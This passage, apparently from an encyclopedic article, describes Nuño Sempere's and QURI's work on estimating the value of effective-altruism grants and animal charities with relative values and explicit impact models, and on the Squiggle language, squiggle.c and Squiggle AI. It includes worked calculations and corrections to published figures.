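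To extend this to all of effective altruism, Sempere guessed that its funders make 300 to 1,000 grants a year. Open Philanthropy had made 216 in 2021 and the Long-Term Future Fund 46, and the FTX Future Fund had announced 113 so far in 2022. Assuming a working week of 30 to 50 hours, valuing them all would take the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 people working full time. Near the middle of the estimate, about 550 grants at 3.5 hours each would take about 1,900 hours, or one person's working year.

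This was less than Sempere had expected. Evaluators can also limit the number of comparisons by sorting the grants into groups, comparing them within each group, and then comparing the best grant from each. Sempere thought that practice might bring the time down to an hour per grant, but warned that splitting one person's work among many people creates extra work in coordinating and switching between tasks.

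The estimate probably leaves out the largest part of the work, which is learning about the grants. Sempere had chosen participants who already knew the grants to avoid the research that strangers would have to do, but few people know much about most of the several hundred grants made each year. Another participant thought that proper evaluation would need much more data, such as a table of everything a programme's grantees had produced, with comments on its quality from others in the field. Lifland doubted the goal of evaluating every grant, and preferred in-depth evaluations of whole organisations or research agendas to shallow estimates for each grant.

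### Estimating the path to impact

The main alternative is to break a grant's effect into steps and estimate each one, ending in a unit people care about. Sempere suggested quality-adjusted life years or basis points of existential risk. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, and existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. In *Simple estimation examples in Squiggle*, Sempere (2022) called such a chain from inputs to outcomes a "pathway to impact".

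The example was GovAI, which had published an account of how its work was supposed to help. One route was to have people in place at AI companies who could put safety strategies into practice, and Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, was by then head of long-term strategy and governance at the AI company DeepMind. Sempere made some very quick guesses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work:

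- a 12% chance that somebody builds AGI before 2030;
- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, if it happens by then;
- a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it, if it happens in Britain;
- an increase from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well, thanks to GovAI.

These guesses date from 2022 and served to illustrate the method. Sempere's post gives the result as a 0.081% reduction in existential risk, or 8.1 basis points, but the product is twice that:

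0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or about 0.16%

Also multiplying by the initial 50% gives the published figure, but that would be a mistake, because the increase from 50% to 55% is already the full five-point improvement.

Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges: 0.01 to 0.3 for AGI before 2030, 0.1 to 0.5 for Britain, 0.8 to 1 for DeepMind, and 0.001 to 0.1 for the improvement, all cut off at 1. The post reports a mean of 0.52%, described as about six times the first estimate, but a later sentence gives the mean as 0.72%. Recalculating from the published ranges gives about 0.05%. The four distributions have means of about 0.090, 0.251, 0.890 and 0.026, and since the factors are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, 0.00052. The 0.52% figure looks like the result of a misplaced decimal point.

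With both corrections, which are not Sempere's, using distributions lowers the estimate to about a third of the first one. Much of the drop comes from the last factor, which Sempere reconsidered while writing the range. Its mean is 2.6%, down from 5% in the first version. The result is also very uncertain, with a median of only about 0.01% and a 90% interval from roughly 0.0005% to 0.2%.

The errors have a limited effect on the conclusion. Sempere cited Zhang's estimate that funders should be prepared to pay $100 million to $1 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.01%, and used the 0.72% figure to value GovAI's work at $7.2 billion to $72 billion. At 0.05%, the work would be worth $500 million to $5 billion, still far more than the $429,770 grant. However, this calculation covers everything GovAI does, while the participants had estimated the difference made by one grant. Comparing the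 two would require knowing what GovAI would have done without the money.

The commenters who discussed the calculation disputed its assumptions but not its arithmetic. Lifland found it too optimistic and trusted it less than most rough calculations, because it ignored field-building (bringing people into AI governance). Lifland thought field-building was GovAI's main route to impact and believed GovAI agreed. Sempere replied that the estimate was crude but meaningful, and pointed to the post's warning that a better figure for the improvement could be anywhere from under 0.5% to over 5%.

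This exchange shows the advantage Sempere saw in explicit models. Lifland could identify a missing route, and anyone can multiply the four numbers and find the mistake. A participant's judgment that the Oxford grant deserves 71 units out of 100 can't be checked in the same way. In *Simple estimation examples in Squiggle*, Sempere had already described relative estimates as much quicker to make but more prone to error and harder to interpret, improve or dispute.

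### Where quick comparisons remained useful

After the experiment, Sempere recommended quick relative estimates for minor decisions and explicit models of the path to impact for major ones. Comparisons could also provide a first evaluation where none existed, or show where people disagreed. Sempere had thought that estimating an outcome such as basis points of risk would take too much effort, but now considered it feasible with some effort. Few small grants have an account of their impact as clear as GovAI's, and writing one for each might take too long, so Sempere hoped for reusable templates.

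One commenter suggested making the quick method even quicker by asking for single numbers instead of distributions. The commenter thought distributions had made the exercise harder for participants, analysts and readers, with little benefit beyond showing that some intervals did not overlap. The commenter also found it unclear what the distributions represented. For example, someone who thinks a line of research has an 80% chance of being useless could multiply their whole range by 0.2, or put most of the probability near zero and leave a long tail. Sempere answered that the second option describes the grant's actual impact, and that the mean of that distribution is the expected value.

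That answer is correct, but the participants needed it before they started. Sempere conceded that single numbers might have been better for this experiment, but he still thought the field should aim for distributions, which can show how much further research would be worth and reveal disagreements that single numbers hide. Sevilla's misplaced grants support the commenter, at least for quick comparisons. If Sevilla had been asked which grant was worth more, and by what factor, he would have put MIRI above Ought, as he intended.

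The poor results concern relative values as a way of asking people for estimates. Sempere distinguished this from using them as a format for storing estimates, which might still be promising however people arrive at the estimates. For instance, if explicit models put one project at 5 basis points and another at 1, one can record that the first is worth five times the second. Gooen had suggested that such ratios would still hold when units change. If people switch from counting life years to counting fractions of humanity's future, or decide that the future is larger than they thought, every absolute figure changes, but the ratio between two similar projects may stay the same. The ratio between a malaria charity and an AI safety grant would be less stable, since a larger future raises the value of one much more than the other. One participant called the results mediocre but was still optimistic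 about relative values, and proposed that people submit their evaluations as long Squiggle files.

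## Squiggle, relative value functions and a version in C (2022 onwards)

Sempere did the calculations about the grants in Squiggle, which QURI released to the public in an early version in 2022. In Squiggle, a variable can hold a probability distribution instead of a number. Users can add, multiply or divide these variables like ordinary numbers, and the result is another distribution.

Squiggle grew out of Guesstimate, an earlier tool of Gooen's that works like a spreadsheet with ranges in its cells. Squiggle models are written as text, which makes large models easier to manage and lets two people compare their versions line by line. In *Squiggle Overview*, Gooen (2021) expected functions to become the language's main feature. A forecaster could submit a function that takes any company and any date up to 2050 and returns a distribution for the company's value, instead of predicting one company's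 value on one date.

### How Squiggle calculates

Sempere later used a small model to compare programming languages. In Squiggle it comes down to one line:

```
mixture([0, 1, 1 to 3, 2 to 10], [0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1])
```

The weights come from two conditions, with probabilities of 80% and 50%, that must both hold for anything to happen. There is a 40% chance that they do. In that case the outcome is 1 half the time, a few ("1 to 3") a quarter of the time, and many ("2 to 10") the remaining quarter. The two ranges are lognormal, with means of about 1.83 and 5.04, so the mean of the whole mixture is

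0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 5.04 ≈ 0.89

The median is 0, because nothing happens in 60% of cases. More than half of the mean comes from the last component, which has only a 10% chance of occurring.

Squiggle has three ways of representing a distribution. The symbolic format stores a formula, which allows exact answers in simple cases. Two lognormals multiplied together make another lognormal, for example, so "1 to 10" times "1 to 10" is about 2 to 51. (Multiplying the ends would give 1 to 100, which is too wide, because two independent factors are rarely both near the same extreme.)

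Most calculations have no such formula, so Squiggle uses Monte Carlo estimation for them. It draws many random values from each distribution, does the arithmetic on each set of draws, and summarises the results. It stores the draws as a sample set. The early online editor drew 1,000 samples by default. For the test model, a mean based on 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.05, and one based on a million by about 0.002.

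The numeric format, called a point set, stores the curve as a list of points. Squiggle needs it for operations on the height of a curve, such as scoring a forecast. In 2021 Squiggle used formulas where it easily could and sampled otherwise. According to *Dist*, the documentation page on distributions, Squiggle now creates sample sets by default, and users have to request formulas.

Squiggle calculates what a person's guesses imply. Gooen meant it for problems with so little data that people have to guess most of the inputs. Its early release could not do Bayesian inference, which revises a starting distribution to fit data and is the speciality of languages such as Stan and PyMC.

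It did have a substitute for very simple cases, which was to multiply the heights of two curves at every point and rescale the result. This is equivalent to combining two independent pieces of evidence. In Gooen's example, one normal distribution has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and the other has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 3. The combined distribution has a mean of about 12.6 and a standard deviation of 2.4.

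Other people did most of the work on the language itself. Gooen was its only active developer in November 2021, and thanked Sebastian Kosch and Sempere for contributing over the previous two years, without listing what each had done. According to Longterm Wiki, Gooen is the lead developer, and the software engineer Slava Matyukhin led the rewrite from version 0.8 to 0.10. Matyukhin also led the development of Squiggle Hub, which *Announcing Squiggle Hub* introduced as a free platform for writing and sharing models. Sempere's best-documented work was using the language. He published example models, shared a spreadsheet that ran Squiggle from Google Sheets, and applied Squiggle to grants and charities.

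### Relative value functions

In 2023 QURI proposed the relative value function, a new format for storing estimates of value. The function takes two items and returns a distribution for the ratio of their values. Gooen led this work and Sempere commented on it.

In QURI's example, someone estimates that giving an average person $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life. The range is huge because incomes vary and it is hard to convert money into health. The same person estimates that giving $5 is worth between 0.005 and 500 minutes.

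Nearly all the uncertainty in these two ranges is about how to convert dollars into minutes, and the conversion rate is the same for both sums. If a random draw makes $1 worth 0.02 minutes, it should make $5 worth about 0.1 minutes, so using the same draws for both gives a ratio of about 5 every time. Anyone who sees only the ranges and treats them as independent will reach the absurd conclusion that $5 is worth between 0.0015 and 17,000 times as much as $1, with more than a one-in-three chance that $1 is worth more.

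A short Squiggle program does this for four items: $1, $5, a 0.001% chance of death and a 0.005% chance of death. With shorter names than QURI's, it looks like this:

```
ss(d) = SampleSet.fromDist(d)

one = 1
five = ss(one * (4.7 to 5))
risk = ss(-(10 to 10k) * one)
bigRisk = ss(risk * (4.7 to 5))

items = {one: one, five: five, risk: risk, bigRisk: bigRisk}
ratio(a, b) = items[a] / items[b]
```

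The function `ss` fixes a set of random draws so that later lines can reuse them. The third item equates a 0.001% chance of death with losing $10 to $10,000, which values a life at $1 million to $1 billion. `ratio("risk", "one")` therefore returns a range from −10,000 to −10. But `ratio("bigRisk", "risk")` returns 4.7 to 5, because the uncertain value of a life cancels out. Four estimates are enough to fill a table of 16 ratios without losing the precision of comparisons like this one.

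One commenter objected that a table like this adds nothing to a utility function, because if every entry is one item's value divided by another's, a single number for each item would reproduce the whole table. Another pointed out that any one row is enough to calculate the rest. Gooen agreed that the table is a way of displaying a utility function, but replied that this calculation works only if the row preserves the correlations, and that ordinary lists of values in one unit almost never do.

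Gooen's reply is right about ordinary lists, but the advantage it describes comes from the shared samples, not the ratios. The program above values everything in dollars, so it is itself a list in one unit. If its draws for each item were published, a reader could recover every ratio exactly. Ratios are still convenient when different people value different groups of items and connect the groups later, because no one has to settle on a unit first.

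Storing ratios also doesn't solve the problem with means that put Ought above MIRI in Sevilla's answers. Using the mean ratio, the small risk of death is as bad as losing about $2,870, but using the mean of the inverse ratio, it is as bad as losing only $35. The median is about $316 in both directions.

Negative values cause problems, as they did in the extractor. If an item's value might be zero, dividing by it produces huge positive or negative numbers. A positive ratio also doesn't show whether both items are good or both are harmful. In QURI's example, two people agree on the ratio between two cultivated meat projects, but one suspects that both do net harm through their effects on insects. Returning a pair of linked values instead of a ratio makes the sign explicit, but such estimates are harder to combine when people disagree about the sign.

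The format also requires people who can program, and software to store and display the results. Like any cost-benefit analysis, it needs clear counterfactuals. For example, one can estimate the value of electing one presidential candidate instead of another, but not the value of a candidate in isolation. Overlap between projects is also a problem, because two projects that could replace each other are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. QURI suggested functions that accept sets of projects, which could also be used to calculate the Shapley values that Sempere had argued for.

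### Animals and animal charities

Sempere tried the format on animal suffering, a subject where few people had made numerical estimates. *Relative values for animal suffering and ACE Top Charities* (Sempere, 2023) estimated the value of the charities that Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) recommended in 2022. ACE scored charities against a rubric, and Sempere wanted to show an alternative. He was on leave from QURI by the time the post came out in May 2023.

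Sempere first valued a year of life for fish, chickens, pigs and cows in human QALYs. He put a happy cow's year at 0.05 to 0.3 QALYs and a tortured cow's at −2 to −0.1. For a farmed cow, he used a normal distribution with a 10% chance of being below −0.2 and a 10% chance of being above 0.1. This implies about a one-in-three chance that a farmed cow's life is worth living. Any ratio with the farmed cow's year as the denominator has no well-defined mean, because the distribution includes zero.

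Sempere then modelled the effects of three projects: the Fish Welfare Initiative, the Open Wing Alliance and Beyond Burgers. For the Fish Welfare Initiative the inputs were:

- 1 to 2 million fish helped so far, and as many shrimp;
- an improvement worth 5% to 50% of each animal's lifetime;
- a shrimp worth 0.3 to 1 times as much as a fish;
- a quarter to a half of the total attributed to 2022.

Sempere treated the fish as salmon, although most of them probably weren't, because figures for salmon were easy to find.

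The last step was to estimate the other charities as multiples of these three projects, much as participants in the grant experiment had used reference grants. The estimate for the Good Food Institute, for example, put two-thirds weight on its being worth 0.01 to 2 times as much as Beyond Burgers and one-third on its resembling a typical top animal charity. The estimate for Compassion USA was 0.05 to 10 times the value of either the Open Wing Alliance or a typical top charity, with equal weight on each. The top of that range is 200 times the bottom, so the estimate adds little beyond a guess that the organisations are roughly comparable.

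The resulting interactive table of ratios placed the Fish Welfare Initiative well below the leading charities. A commenter from the organisation broadly agreed, estimating that it was about an order of magnitude behind some of the most effective groups. Sempere replied that one order of magnitude wasn't much for estimates this speculative.

The formula for the Fish Welfare Initiative appears to contain a mistake. It divides the value of a salmon's year by the salmon's lifespan in years, but should multiply, since a longer life contains more years to improve. This makes the charity's estimated value a quarter of what it should be if the fish lives two years, and a ninth if it lives three. Correcting the mistake could close much of the gap, unless the other estimates contain it too.

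Sempere gave the estimates at most one star out of five. His main criticism was that they expressed what he personally valued after brief reflection. He suggested that a later version might let users enter their own values or choose between philosophical views. He thought ACE might find the estimates useful as a template, even though the numbers were mediocre.

### squiggle.c

In August 2023 Sempere published a replacement for Squiggle written in C. He wrote in *squiggle.c* that he wanted a reliable alternative that "addresses my frustrations" with the original. He wanted users to be able to rely on the library without wondering whether it had caused an error, and readers with some technical knowledge to be able to understand all of it. The core is fewer than 230 lines long, and the whole library fewer than 700.

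A model in squiggle.c consists of sampler functions. Each returns one random value, and a larger sampler can call smaller ones. The test model has samplers for 0, 1, a few and many, and a fifth that picks one of these four according to the weights and returns its value. The program runs the fifth sampler a million times and summarises the results.

This removes an ambiguity that bothered Sempere. Suppose a is "1 to 10", b is twice a, and c is b divided by a. If Squiggle uses the same draws for a throughout, c is always 2. If it makes new draws for a each time, c ranges from about 0.4 to 10. In C the programmer has to choose, either by saving one draw and reusing it or by calling the sampler twice. Squiggle's current default, sample sets, gives 2.

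Writing in C also leaves more work to the user. One of Sempere's examples reproduces a published estimate of the chance that humanity is alone in the universe. It includes the probability 1 − *e*^−*b*, where *b* can be so small that the computer rounds the result to zero. Sempere had to work out when this would happen and use *b* instead, which is almost equal to the probability when *b* is small.

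Sampling handles very long tails badly in any language. Sempere's 2023 post on *squiggle.c* includes tests that drew 1 to 10 million samples from known distributions and compared their means with the exact ones. For one lognormal, the sampled mean was 87,152 and the exact mean 123,887, and the sampled standard deviation was too low by a factor of about 550. This distribution has a median below 1, but more than half of its mean comes from the top one-millionth of its values, so the estimates depend on whether a run happens to include a few of them.

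That lognormal has a 90% range of about seven orders of magnitude, which is extreme but narrower than Leech's scale for research works. With "10 to 10k", the sampled mean passed the test and the standard deviation was about 9% too low. Sempere recommended tools that can work with formulas, including the original Squiggle, to anyone who cares about the far tails.

Sempere reports his main speed measurements in *Time to BOTEC*, whose title refers to back-of-the-envelope calculations. He wrote the test model in six languages, with two versions in C, and timed a million samples in each.

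| Language | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| C, optimised, 16 threads | 6 ms | 222 |
| Nim | 68 ms | 84 |
| C, simple version | 292 ms | 149 |
| JavaScript | 732 ms | 69 |
| Squiggle | 1.5 s | 14 |
| R | 7.0 s | 49 |
| Python | 16.6 s | 56 |

The optimised C program ran about 250 times as fast as Squiggle, but its code was 16 times as long. Part of the gain in speed came from picking a component first and drawing only from that one. A simple program draws a million values from each of the two ranges and discards most of them, while the faster one needs only about 200,000 draws from the two ranges combined. Splitting the work across 16 threads also made the program faster. The programmer Jorge Sierra first added the threading.

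Sempere didn't consider this a fair comparison of the languages. He had put more effort into C and Nim, thought his inexperience might explain Python's slowness, and had not used multiple threads in R. He also doubted that the Squiggle program had drawn a million samples, and did not plan to check. If it drew fewer, Squiggle is slower than it appears in the table.

For a quick estimate, Squiggle's run time of 1.5 seconds matters less than having to write only 14 lines of code instead of 222. But Sempere was thinking of models 100 or 1,000 times as complicated. If run time grows in proportion to complexity, the largest would take about 26 minutes in Squiggle and 6 seconds in the optimised C program.

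Sempere later used squiggle.c in consulting projects that he called important, but he offered other users no guarantees and said he might rewrite it in another language. He also made a smaller tool because squiggle.c was sometimes "too complicated". *A minimalist calculator for fermi estimation* (2024) describes this tool, a command-line program that updates a running estimate each time the user enters a new range. Its example starts with 5 to 12 million and, after six more steps, arrives at 1.1 to 104. Sempere wrote that he forgot about the speed test most of the time.

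### Estimates written by language models

QURI meanwhile tried to remove the need to program. It had found that even subject experts struggled with basic coding and often made mistakes in their models. By early 2025 it had released Squiggle AI, which uses a language model to turn a question in ordinary English into a Squiggle program.

According to Gooen's *Introducing Squiggle AI*, the tool writes a first version of a model and keeps correcting it until it runs. It can then check the results for suspicious numbers and improve the documentation. At the time, it used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A run took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes, cost $0.10 to $0.35, and usually produced 100 to 200 lines. Gooen's time for building a model fell from 2–3 hours to 10–30 minutes. In the months before the announcement, 30 people outside the team had run it 168 times.

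QURI had no measure of how good the estimates were, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most projects. Gooen found that they were often highly overconfident and tended to leave out important considerations. One valued the social benefits a teenager gets from smoking at $500 to $2,000 a year. Repeated runs on the same question often gave very different results, so Gooen advised generating two to four models and adjusting them heavily.

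One commenter asked why QURI maintained its own language when Python had comparable tools and a much larger community. Gooen answered that Squiggle's interface suited this kind of estimate and that QURI could easily change it. Most of the work on Squiggle AI would also carry over to another language, and Gooen was open to having it produce Python.

In February 2025 QURI's *$300 Fermi Model Competition* invited people to use AI for Fermi estimates, rough calculations built from a few guesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the judges, alongside the QURI team. One participant commented that they expected to make many future estimates by generating a Squiggle model and then adjusting it.

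By January 2026, QURI had published Gooen's proposal for "opinion fuzzing", which involves asking several language models a question, with varied wording and simulated points of view, and measuring how much the answers differ. Sempere had recommended a similar check on people's answers in 2021.

Squiggle has not reached version 1.0. In 2022 its developers expected to get there in 3 to 20 months, but the January 2025 release was version 0.10.0. Gooen announced in 2026 that QURI was moving into maintenance mode.
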